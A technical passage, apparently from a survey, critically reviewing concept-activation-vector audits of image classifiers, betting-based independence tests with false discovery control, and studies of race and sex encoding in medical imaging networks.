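Even with ideal example images, a linear classifier can give the wrong vector, because its task is to separate two groups of images and not to find how the concept changes the activation. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show this with activations of two numbers. Adding the concept moves an activation by exactly (1, 0), so this is the true concept direction. Each activation also contains two kinds of noise, neither of which has anything to do with the concept:

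- independent noise with variance σ² in each entry
- shared noise along the direction (sin φ, cos φ), with variance 1

Now consider a vector (1, w). The average dot product with it is always 1 higher for images with the concept, whatever w is, because the concept does not change the second entry. The choice of w affects only how widely the dot products scatter around the two averages:

variance = σ² + w²σ² + (sin φ + w cos φ)²

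The groups overlap least when this variance is smallest. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = −(sin φ × cos φ) / (σ² + cos² φ)

With φ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, w is −0.5 / 0.625 = −0.8, so the best separating vector is (1, −0.8), about 39° away from the true direction. Its second entry cancels the shared noise in the first, which reduces the variance from 0.625 to 0.225. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 85%, even though the vector is now a less accurate estimate of the concept direction.

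The error can produce a false positive. For example, a network's logit might have the gradient (0, −1) for every image. The concept changes only the first entry, so the network does not use it, and the concept sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0. Along (1, −0.8), scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is about 0.62 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 although the concept has no effect.

The remedy of Pahde and colleagues is to reverse the regression. A linear classifier predicts the concept label t from the activation *a*, whereas their pattern-based CAV predicts the activation from the label:

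a ≈ t × h + b

Here *t* is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others. The least-squares fit predicts the average activation of each group, so *b* is the average without the concept and *b* + *h* is the average with it. The vector *h* is therefore the difference between the two averages. The noise has the same average in both groups, so it cancels out, leaving *h* = (1, 0) apart from sampling error.

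To test this on real networks, the researchers needed to know the true concept direction, so they added timestamps to skin images, brightened hand X-rays, and changed single body parts in computer-generated pictures of birds. For each image, the true direction was the difference between the activations with and without the change. The pattern-based vectors had higher cosine similarity with the true directions than the classifier-based vectors did at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on all three datasets. As expected, the classifier-based vectors were better at separating the two groups of images.

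The birds also allowed a test of TCAV itself. Each of the ten classes differed from the others in only one part, such as the beak, so the network had to use that part. The researchers measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. The pattern-based vectors reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier-based ones fell short. This measure is too loose, because a score of 0 also gives the maximum distance, even though it would mean that a class's defining part *lowers* its logit. In ResNet18, every type of vector reached the maximum, as would happen if only linear steps remained after the chosen layer.

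Correcting a network is a more practical test of the vectors. When the researchers used RR-ClArC, the method that penalises concept sensitivity, to make VGG16 ignore the timestamps, accuracy on timestamped skin images rose from 0.28 to 0.69 with the pattern-based vector, but only to 0.37 with the best classifier-based vector. The advantage was much smaller in ResNet-50 (0.71 against 0.69) and for real band-aids in VGG16 (0.79 against 0.78), and the vision transformer showed no clear advantage. How much the choice of vector matters therefore depends on the network and the artefact.

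The method removes only features that are equally common in both groups. If an unrelated feature is higher on average in the concept images, the difference between the averages includes it. A pattern-based "ruler" vector would therefore still partly represent the dim lighting, no matter how many images the auditor collected.

### High accuracy without the concept

The clinical vectors in the melanoma case were suspect because of their low accuracy, but even high accuracy would not have shown that they were right. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes without ever showing them the concept, and the probes still detected it fairly often. They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, with 50 training images that showed the object and 50 that didn't.

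For "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without horses. Across all 148 concepts, the second probes had an average accuracy of 74% on the original task, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

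The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that tend to accompany the object, such as grass around horses. The similarity of 0.62 somewhat exaggerates this reliance, because they chose the second probe's images for lying on the "horse" side of the first probe's boundary. Some of these images may also show features that horses share, such as a cow's brown coat and four legs. The 74% is stronger evidence, since it shows that a probe can come within a few points of normal accuracy without learning what distinguishes the concept from things that resemble or accompany it.

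Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of alignment, meaning how well a vector represents the intended concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random one.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from the object itself. To compute it, they multiply each activation entry by the matching entry of the vector and add up the products at each position.
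- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the dot product with the vector changes when they flip the image, remove its colour, add noise or replace the background.

They compared several types of vector, including one trained to match an outline of the object. They also tested versions that give a feature the same weight at every position, which removes most of the spatial dependence described above.

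| Type of vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern-based | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier, same weight everywhere | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained on outlines, same weight everywhere | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The vectors trained on outlines did better on both measures of alignment, although an auditor going by ordinary accuracy would choose a classifier. All the hard accuracies are close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. These low scores may exaggerate the reliance on backgrounds, since an object pasted into a random scene looks unnatural and could cause even a good probe to fail. Using the same weight at every position improved hard accuracy for every type of vector and takes no extra effort, so it is a sensible default for concepts that can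 appear anywhere.

The pattern-based vectors had the lowest hard accuracy, and more training images did not improve it. This fits the limitation described above. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception. Pattern-based vectors are thus better at ignoring unrelated noise, but no better at ignoring features that accompany the concept.

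Augmentation robustness is the least useful of the three measures. The score is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to the change in the activation. In a space with about 100,000 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a random vector, which represents nothing, would score about 0.997. The ordinary classifier vectors score lower, from 0.938 to 0.989.

### "Dog" across 1,000 classes

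Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also computed a TCAV score for "dog" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. They departed from standard TCAV by using photographs of dogs for every class and counting how often a small step along the "dog" vector raised the *probability* of the class. The scores were about 70% for dog breeds and mostly close to 50% for the other classes. All the types of vector gave similar patterns, apart from a small constant shift.

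This is some of the better evidence that a concept vector can represent roughly what its name suggests. The breeds are positive controls and most other classes are negative controls, and an arbitrary vector would be unlikely to separate them. Using probabilities may also explain why the breeds did not score higher. If an image has a probability of 0.6 for poodle and 0.4 for beagle, a step that raises the poodle logit by 0.2 and the beagle logit by 0.3 reduces the probability of poodle to 0.58. TCAV then counts the image as one where "dog" makes poodle less likely, although both logits rose.

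At several late layers, however, the scores for dog breeds did not stand out, even though probes usually become more accurate in later layers. An auditor who chose the layer by accuracy alone could have missed the effect. The test is also hard to repeat in medicine, where a melanoma classifier may have only two classes and no obvious group that should respond to a given sign.

### Two collections of example images

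The choice of example images can change the vector even when the labels are correct. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same scene-recognition network, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from the Pascal dataset. Both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well, with average ROC areas of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

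The researchers suspect that the collections' different content is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The two-dimensional example above suggests another reason. If the shared noise runs along φ = 45° in one collection and −45° in the other, the best separating vectors are (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is only 0.22, although the concept changes the activation by (1, 0) in both collections. The low similarities may therefore partly reflect how classifiers cancel noise rather than a difference in how the network represents the concept.

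Different vectors can lead to the same score. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but with a gradient of (1, 1) both have a positive concept sensitivity. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores, so their result shows that the scores could change with the images but doesn't show how often they do.

They found clearer changes in explanations with another method, which predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. An auditor who saw only the Pascal concepts might look for a strange shortcut that the network doesn't use.

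Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues point out in *Concept Activation Vectors: A Unifying View and Adversarial Attacks* that the choice of comparison images is also rather arbitrary, and they show that someone can deliberately shift the scores.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example images that resemble the network's training data and choosing only concepts that a simple model can learn easily, though they note that choosing such concepts does not by itself make an explanation correct. A simple model would probably struggle to learn most of the clinical signs in the melanoma case but would easily learn the rulers and dark corners. This is a problem for medical audits, because the concepts doctors most want to ask about may have the least reliable vectors.

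## Tests with a guaranteed rate of false findings

Even when a vector represents its concept well, an auditor still needs a test to separate real findings from chance. The permutation test of Pfau and colleagues guarantees its rate of false findings only for concepts that the network does not encode. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests whether the output and the concept vary together from image to image, instead of using the gradient. Its guarantee also covers concepts that the network encodes, as long as the output is statistically independent of them.

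### Three null hypotheses

The method starts from a concept score Z_j for each image. Like the bias score of Pahde and colleagues, it is the dot product of the image's activation with the vector for concept j. Let Ŷ be the network's output for one class, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". Teneggi and Sulam test three null hypotheses:

- **Marginal:** Ŷ ⊥ Z_j. Knowing how much of the concept an image contains does not help to predict the output.
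- **Conditional:** Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_−j. Knowing this does not help once the scores of all the other concepts on the auditor's list, Z_−j, are known.
- **Single-image:** Ŷ_S∪{j} has the same distribution as Ŷ_S. Here S is a set of other concepts. The auditor collects activations that match the image's scores for S and records the outputs. Also matching the image's score for concept j does not change how these outputs are distributed.

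For example, the output for "dog" may depend marginally on "stick" because dogs and sticks often appear together. But if the auditor already knows the scores for "tail" and "paws", the score for "stick" may add no information about the output, in which case the conditional null hypothesis is true.

A logit can depend statistically on a concept even when its sensitivity to that concept is zero. Suppose an activation has one entry for the size of a lesion and one for a ruler, and doctors place rulers only next to large lesions. The activations are then (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If the logit equals the first entry, its gradient is (1, 0) and its sensitivity along the ruler vector (0, 1) is 0. Yet the ruler score predicts the logit perfectly, so the marginal null hypothesis is false. The conditional test gives the right answer, because the ruler adds nothing once the size is known, but only if the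 auditor included lesion size in the list of concepts. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, with at least three dimensions, a zero dot product between the classifier's weights and the concept vector neither implies independence nor follows from it.

### Testing by betting

To test a null hypothesis, the auditor plays a game against it. The wealth K starts at 1, and in round t it changes by a factor that depends on the bet v and the payoff κ, both between −1 and 1:

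K_t = K_t−1 × (1 + v_t × κ_t)

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate α of 5%. A bet of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 multiply the wealth by 1.2. If this happened in every round, the wealth would be 18.5 after 16 rounds and 22.2 after 17, so the auditor would reject at round 17.

In each round of the marginal test, the payoff comes from comparing real data with shuffled data. The auditor takes two new images and swaps their concept scores. Suppose the outputs for "dog" are 0.9 and 0.2, and the scores for "paws" are 0.8 and 0.1. In a simple version of the test, the auditor checks whether high outputs go with high scores by multiplying each output by its score and adding the products. The real pairs give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the swapped pairs give 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1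 and 1, turns the difference of 0.49 into a payoff of 0.45. If the output is independent of "paws", the swapped pairs are as likely as the real ones, so a payoff of −0.45 is as likely as one of 0.45 and the average payoff is 0. The actual method replaces the multiplication with a kernel, a similarity measure that can also detect curved relationships, and uses earlier rounds to estimate how real pairs differ from shuffled ones.

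The error rate stays at or below 5% no matter when the auditor stops, because nobody can expect to make money in a fair game. If an auditor testing an irrelevant concept had a 6% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20, stopping at that point would give them an expected wealth of at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, more than the 1 they started with. Ville's inequality makes this argument exact. The auditor can therefore check the result after every round, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value increases the chance of a false positive.

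The auditor can bet in any way, as long as they choose each bet before seeing that round's data. A better strategy finds real dependence sooner. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) proposes a strategy that detected dependence more often than the one Teneggi and Sulam use, on three problems that did not involve image concepts.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how many rounds the test takes to reject. If it rejects for "paws" after 40 rounds and for "tail" after 200, they rank "paws" as more important. This ranking is useful when both concepts are significant, since two p-values below 0.05 do not show which effect is larger. However, the speed of rejection reflects how closely the concept score and the output vary together, so a concept that the network ignores can still rank first. Teneggi and Sulam also note that they have no statistical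 guarantee for the rejection times.

### Testing many concepts at once

The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. With m concepts, Teneggi and Sulam require a wealth of m/α for the first finding, m/(2α) for the second, m/(3α) for the third, and so on. For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, these thresholds are 400, 200 and 133. If the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, it takes 33 rounds to reach 400, compared with 17 to reach the single-concept threshold of 20.

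To see why this limits the false discovery rate, suppose the auditor reports R concepts. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of false findings. Every reported concept has a wealth of at least 400/R, so 1/R is at most its wealth divided by 400. The share of false findings is therefore at most the total wealth of the irrelevant concepts divided by 400. There are at most 20 irrelevant concepts, each with an expected wealth of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most 20/400 = 5%. Expected values add up the same way however the tests depend on each other, so the bound still holds when an auditor tests related concepts on the same images. This is an advantage over the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

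This argument does not fully cover the published algorithm. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) explains that the expected wealth is at most 1 at a *stopping time*, a time the auditor can choose using only the data so far. Suppose "paws" reaches a wealth of 200 at round 100 and then falls to 10, and "tail" reaches 400 at round 300. The algorithm accepts "tail", lowers the threshold to 200, and then accepts "paws" because of its wealth at round 100. But at round 100 the auditor could not have known that 200 would be enough. The chance that an irrelevant concept ever reaches a wealth of x is still at most 1/x, which guarantees a false discovery rate below about 18% for 20 concepts, but not below 5%.

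The auditor could restore the 5% guarantee by comparing the wealth of all concepts at a final round fixed in advance. For an auditor who prefers to stop once enough concepts qualify, *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) adds the condition that each game must be fair even to someone who has seen the data from all the other tests.

### Counting coloured digits

Teneggi and Sulam first checked the tests on artificial data with known dependence, using 100 repetitions with up to 1,000 samples each. All three tests kept the false-positive rate within 5%, and they rejected the null hypothesis faster when the dependence was stronger. But with a linear kernel, the conditional test never detected the dependence, however strong it was, which makes it useless to an auditor even though it would meet any guarantee about false positives.

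They then trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 pictures of coloured digits to count how many of each kind a picture contained, which it did with over 99% accuracy. In these pictures, the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, but not on those of blue twos or purple sevens. The marginal test correctly ranked blue twos and purple sevens last. The conditional test needed more data, and with 100 samples it ranked blue twos above green fives.

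When a picture contained an orange three, the single-image test nearly always found that green fives were important for the predicted number of red threes. It found no such effect in pictures without one. Heat maps highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam see this as a weakness of heat maps, because users would not learn that the prediction depends on the green fives.

For an audit, the heat maps may be more accurate. Guessing the number of red threes from the other digits would give the right answer at most 90% of the time, so a network with an accuracy above 99% must use the red threes themselves. Its output depends statistically on the green fives because the number of red threes in a picture tends to vary with the number of green fives. A perfect counting program that ignored green fives would get the same test result.

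The guarantee therefore does not limit the false positives that matter most in an audit. If a disease is more common among the men in a set of chest X-rays, the output of any accurate classifier will be marginally dependent on sex, even if the network does not use sex. The test would correctly reject independence, but an auditor who concluded that the network relies on sex would be wrong. The conditional test helps only if the other concepts on the list capture the signs of disease that the network uses.

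### Animals, birds and everyday objects

Teneggi and Sulam used eight vision-language models, including CLIP, in their experiments on real photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects. None of the photographs were medical. These models place images and text in the same space, so an auditor can get a concept vector by typing "paws" instead of collecting example images.

The marginal and conditional tests were compared with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which replaces the original classifier with a linear model that uses only concept scores. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, measures how well the concepts reported as important match the labels. Agreement measures how similar the rankings from different vision-language models are, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top concepts.

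| Photographs | Method | F1 score | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | Marginal test | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Animals (AwA2) | Conditional test | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Animals (AwA2) | PCBM | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Birds (CUB) | Single-image test | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Objects (Imagenette) | Marginal test | no labels | 0.51 |
| Objects (Imagenette) | Conditional test | no labels | 0.54 |
| Objects (Imagenette) | Single-image test | no labels | 0.59 |
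| Objects (Imagenette) | PCBM | no labels | 0.45 |

For each of ten animal species, the researchers tested ten attributes that the species has and ten that it lacks, and counted the top ten in the ranking as important. A random ranking would place five correct attributes in the top ten on average, for an F1 score of 0.5, so the conditional test's 0.57 is slightly better than chance. The labels are also a rough standard, since the absence of stripes could help a model to recognise a lion. The published list gives Dalmatians the same attributes as elephants, including tusks, though this may be a misprint.

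The much better score of 0.93 for birds does not show that the concept vectors were accurate, because the researchers used human labels in their place for this experiment. They also chose attributes that were present in the image and much more common in its species than in other birds. Images that share such an attribute are more likely to show that species, so any accurate classifier would give them higher outputs for that species on average, whether or not it used the attribute.

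### When the game is not quite fair

The conditional and single-image tests are exact only if the auditor can draw samples from the right distribution. In each round of the conditional test, the auditor replaces the real "stick" score with one drawn at random from images that have the same "tail", "paws" and other scores. Nobody knows this distribution for real photographs. Teneggi and Sulam estimate it by picking an image at random, with more weight on images whose other scores are similar, and adding a little noise to its "stick" score.

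Few photographs match closely on 19 other concepts, so the estimate has to include looser matches. The researchers set the weights so that each estimate draws on the equivalent of 2,000 images, more than a fifth of Imagenette's 9,469 training images. If the match is too loose, the random "stick" scores will fit the "paws" scores less well than the real ones do. The auditor can then win bets because sticks and paws tend to appear together, even if the output has no further link to sticks.

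Small errors of this kind accumulate. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate for a game in which the average payoff under the null hypothesis can be as high as U_t instead of 0:

false-positive rate ≤ α × exp(sum of v_t × U_t)

With bets of 0.5 and an average payoff of 0.002 in each of 800 rounds, bet times payoff sums to 0.8, and the bound on the rate of false findings rises from 5% to 11%. With an average payoff of 0.005, the bound rises to 37%. The true rate may be lower, but the auditor can no longer rely on the 5% bound.

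Every conditional test needs some assumption like this. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites a proof that, for continuous data, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every distribution that fits the null hypothesis will detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) similarly note in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* that knockoffs, a related method, depend heavily on an accurate estimate of the data's distribution to control false discoveries. Their alternative avoids this estimate, but its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

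Inaccurate concept vectors can also lead to false findings. According to *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026), replacing the variable that a test holds fixed with a numerical summary does not generally preserve conditional independence. Suppose the output depends only on paws, but the "paws" vector misses paws that are partly hidden. The "stick" score may then help to predict the output because it carries information about the hidden paws. The conditional test would correctly reject its null hypothesis about the *scores*, but the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network uses sticks.

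The guarantee also assumes that the images are independent, which is often untrue in medicine. If the data include many images of one patient, and these happen to show a ruler and get high melanoma scores, the auditor can learn this coincidence from the first few images and win bets on the rest. Using one image per patient would avoid this.

### Later methods and medical uses

No published audit seems to apply these betting tests to a medical image classifier, although doctors do ask conditional questions. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) gives the example of whether a tumour's molecular profile adds information about a patient's outcome once the tissue's appearance is known. A later section describes a conditional independence check on brain-age predictions. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical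 Data-Based Prediction* (2025) also offers error control for data such as brain images, but it tests input features instead of named concepts.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) is closer to a medical concept audit. It repeats the scoring on resampled sets of images, uses a t-test to compare the average score with zero, and applies a Bonferroni correction. As with the t-test of Kim and colleagues, enough repetitions can make a trivial score significant.

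*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* avoids the sampling step. It uses regressions to predict both the correct answer and a unit's activation from the rest of the layer, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It tests large groups of units first and moves to smaller groups only within those that give a positive result, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at about 5%. The paper also applies the test to relevance scores, which reflect how the network uses each unit. In a simulation with 32 units, this version identified the eight that were both informative and used, and did not flag eight that were informative but unused.

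The method also missed eight shortcut units, which the network used although they carried no information about the correct answer. It missed them because it tests units against the correct answer instead of the network's output. A robustness audit is meant to find such units, so the method is unsuitable for one. The researchers have so far applied it only to models of DNA, where it selected 112 of 352 units for closer study.

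### Heart recordings and retrained networks

Even a valid test applies only to one network and one set of concept vectors. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested whether TCAV findings hold when the same network is trained again. Their small convolutional network, AFNet, detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second windows from 84 day-long recordings. It had an area under the ROC curve of 0.976 on patients who were not in its training data.

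The researchers tested three concepts (irregular timing between heartbeats, abnormal beats, and closeness in time to a rhythm change) at each of three layers. For each combination of concept and layer, they trained 200 vectors on random selections of windows and compared their TCAV scores with those of 200 vectors trained on random labels. Eight of the nine combinations were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

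The vector for irregular timing might simply separate windows with atrial fibrillation from windows without it, because irregular timing is a defining feature of the disease. To prevent this, the researchers retrained the vectors using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same. One changed direction, one lost significance and one became significant.

They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis. In the table, a plus means the concept's scores were higher than the random ones, a minus means lower, and brackets mark nonsignificant results.

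| Concept | Layer | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + + + + |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − + + (+) |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−) + (−) + |
| Abnormal beats | Early | + | + + + + |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | − | − + + + |
| Abnormal beats | Final | + | (−) + + + |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | − − − + |
| Rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − − − − |
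| Rhythm change | Final | − | (+) − + + |

Jennah and colleagues report that three combinations replicated, four reversed and two were inconclusive. But by their own rule, a result replicates only if it is significant in the same direction in all five networks. Rhythm change at the middle layer was not significant in the original network, so only two combinations qualify, both at the early layer. The four reversals are clearer, since in each case at least two retrained networks gave significant results in the opposite direction to the original.

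Some of these reversals may be small differences that the test made look important. The main test, a permutation test, shuffled the finished scores rather than the concept labels of the windows, so like the t-test of Kim and colleagues, it tested only whether two averages differ. If the concept's average was slightly above the random one in the original network and slightly below it in a retrained network, the study could count a significant reversal even though both results were close to chance.

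The networks may also really differ in how they use the concepts, since two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covers only one architecture and one dataset, and five networks are too few to estimate how often a concept finding would reverse elsewhere, as Jennah and colleagues acknowledge.

An auditor who wants to know what one finished network does can test only that network. But if the developer retrains it, even on the same data, the auditor should repeat the audit, because the test's 5% error rate applies only to the old version.

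## Patient demographics in X-ray and mammogram classifiers

A concept finding that survives retraining still does not show that a network treats patients unfairly. Fairness audits often confuse three questions. For a chest X-ray network and the attribute "sex", they are:

- **Encoding:** Can a linear probe read the patient's sex from the activations?
- **Concept sensitivity:** Does the output change when an activation moves along the "female" vector?
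- **Error rates:** Does the network miss disease, or raise false alarms, more often in one sex than in the other?

TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept, and a network that is more sensitive to "female" can have more equal error rates for women and men. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a lung disease, and a network reports the disease when its logit is above 0. The signs are fainter in the women's images, perhaps because breast tissue covers part of the lungs. Network A relies on the visible signs and detects the disease in 90 of the men but only 80 of the women. A step towards "female" raises its logit by 0.01 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.01 in the other half, too little to change any diagnosis. Network B is the same, except that it adds 0.5 to the logit for women. This exactly makes up for the fainter signs, so it detects the disease in 90 of the women too.

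| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score for "female" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Women with the disease detected | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Men with the disease detected | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Gap in detection rates | 10 points | 0 points |

An auditor who looked only at the TCAV scores would clear network A, which misses twice as many women as men, and flag network B. If the developer then removed B's dependence on sex, B would become the same as A and also miss twice as many women as men.

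### Reading race and sex from the activations

In 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists are not known to be able to do. Race could also be predicted from the activations of networks trained only to detect disease, which raised the concern that such networks use race in their diagnoses.

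Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe proves little about how a network detects disease. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race. The area under the ROC curve was 0.78 to 0.80 for White, Asian and Black patients. The same test on a network trained only on the everyday photographs in ImageNet gave 0.77 to 0.79. That network had not been trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to recognise race as a way of detecting disease. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75.

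*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar result for mammograms. Race classifiers built on breast-density networks reached areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the density network was trained on data with differences in race. A probe therefore mainly shows that the image contains information about race and that the network has not discarded it.

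### Whether stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

The best evidence that encoding matters for fairness comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how accurately a probe could predict the attribute and how much error rates differed between two groups. They counted the errors most likely to delay treatment, which were missed disease and ill patients labelled "no finding".

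Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger error gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (air around a lung). *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this kind of correlation as a test for shortcuts. But the correlation alone does not show that a network uses age, because a training setting that makes the network encode age more strongly might also widen its error gap for another reason.

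Retraining gives stronger evidence. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Training methods that gave more weight to the worst-served group, or removed group information from the activations, could close this gap while keeping a similar overall area under the ROC curve. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on outside data. But the networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings.

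*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a June 2026 study by Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They tested foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. They trained a linear classifier for each of ten findings on the models' final activations for 230,697 X-rays. Then they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from a patient attribute, retrained the classifier, and recorded the drop in area under the ROC curve. The table gives averages over six models.

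| Attribute | ROC area for reading the attribute | Drop in ROC area for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The best predictor of the drop was the odds ratio between attribute and finding, which measures how strongly the two are associated among the patients. This explains why age, with a drop of 0.012, mattered more than sex. Enlarged hearts and fluid in or around the lungs become more common with age and are visible on an X-ray, while sex was only weakly associated with most of the ten findings.

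Removing race hardly changed the gap in ROC area between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. If race had caused the gap by a simple linear route, removing race should have narrowed it. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead widened it to 0.079.

The small drops do not show that the original classifiers ignored sex and race, because the researchers retrained each classifier after the removal. If a classifier had used sex, and body size was just as informative, the retrained classifier could use body size instead with no drop. The removal was also only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex afterwards with a ROC area of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Part of the race gap may also be noise, since the difference between the best and worst of four groups is positive even when only chance separates them.

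The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates, whereas Yeonsu Kim and colleagues left the networks frozen and compared areas under the ROC curve. Neither study calculated TCAV scores, which could only have been 0 or 1 for the linear classifiers in the 2026 study.

Error rates can mislead too, because they depend on who is in the test set. In the CheXpert data, Glocker and colleagues found that the network wrongly labelled 23% of ill Black patients "no finding", compared with 20% of ill White patients. After they resampled the test images to balance race, age and the prevalence of disease, the rate was 20% for both. The gap remained for pleural effusion. The network detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, so even where the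 gap disappears, doctors may have diagnosed one group less accurately than the other.

### Training race out of mammogram and X-ray networks

*Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) uses concept vectors to help make chest X-ray and mammogram networks unlearn race while still doing their main task. The researchers used the vectors to identify the convolutional layers that learn race and retrained the network only up to that point, which limited the loss of accuracy. They removed the race information through adversarial training, in which an extra branch learns to predict race and the shared layers learn to make this harder.

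The original networks had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.57 on chest X-rays from outside the training data, compared with 0.81 for networks fine-tuned in the usual way and 0.87 for the debiased networks. The mammogram networks were trained on data from White, Black and Asian patients. Debiasing raised their average area under the curve from 0.80 to 0.86 on outside data from mainly Hispanic patients.

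These gains in robustness do not show whether the networks became fairer, because an average ROC area can rise while the gap between groups stays the same or grows. The headline results do not include group gaps or concept scores before and after training, so they cannot show whether a lower concept score went with a smaller gap.

The starting value of 0.57 is close to what guessing would give, so it also needs an explanation. When Glocker and colleagues trained on one large chest X-ray collection and tested on another, ROC areas fell by at most 0.03. A much larger fall suggests that the original network relied on something specific to the hospital that supplied its training data, or that the outside images were unusual. Adversarial training might have reduced that problem even if race had little to do with it.

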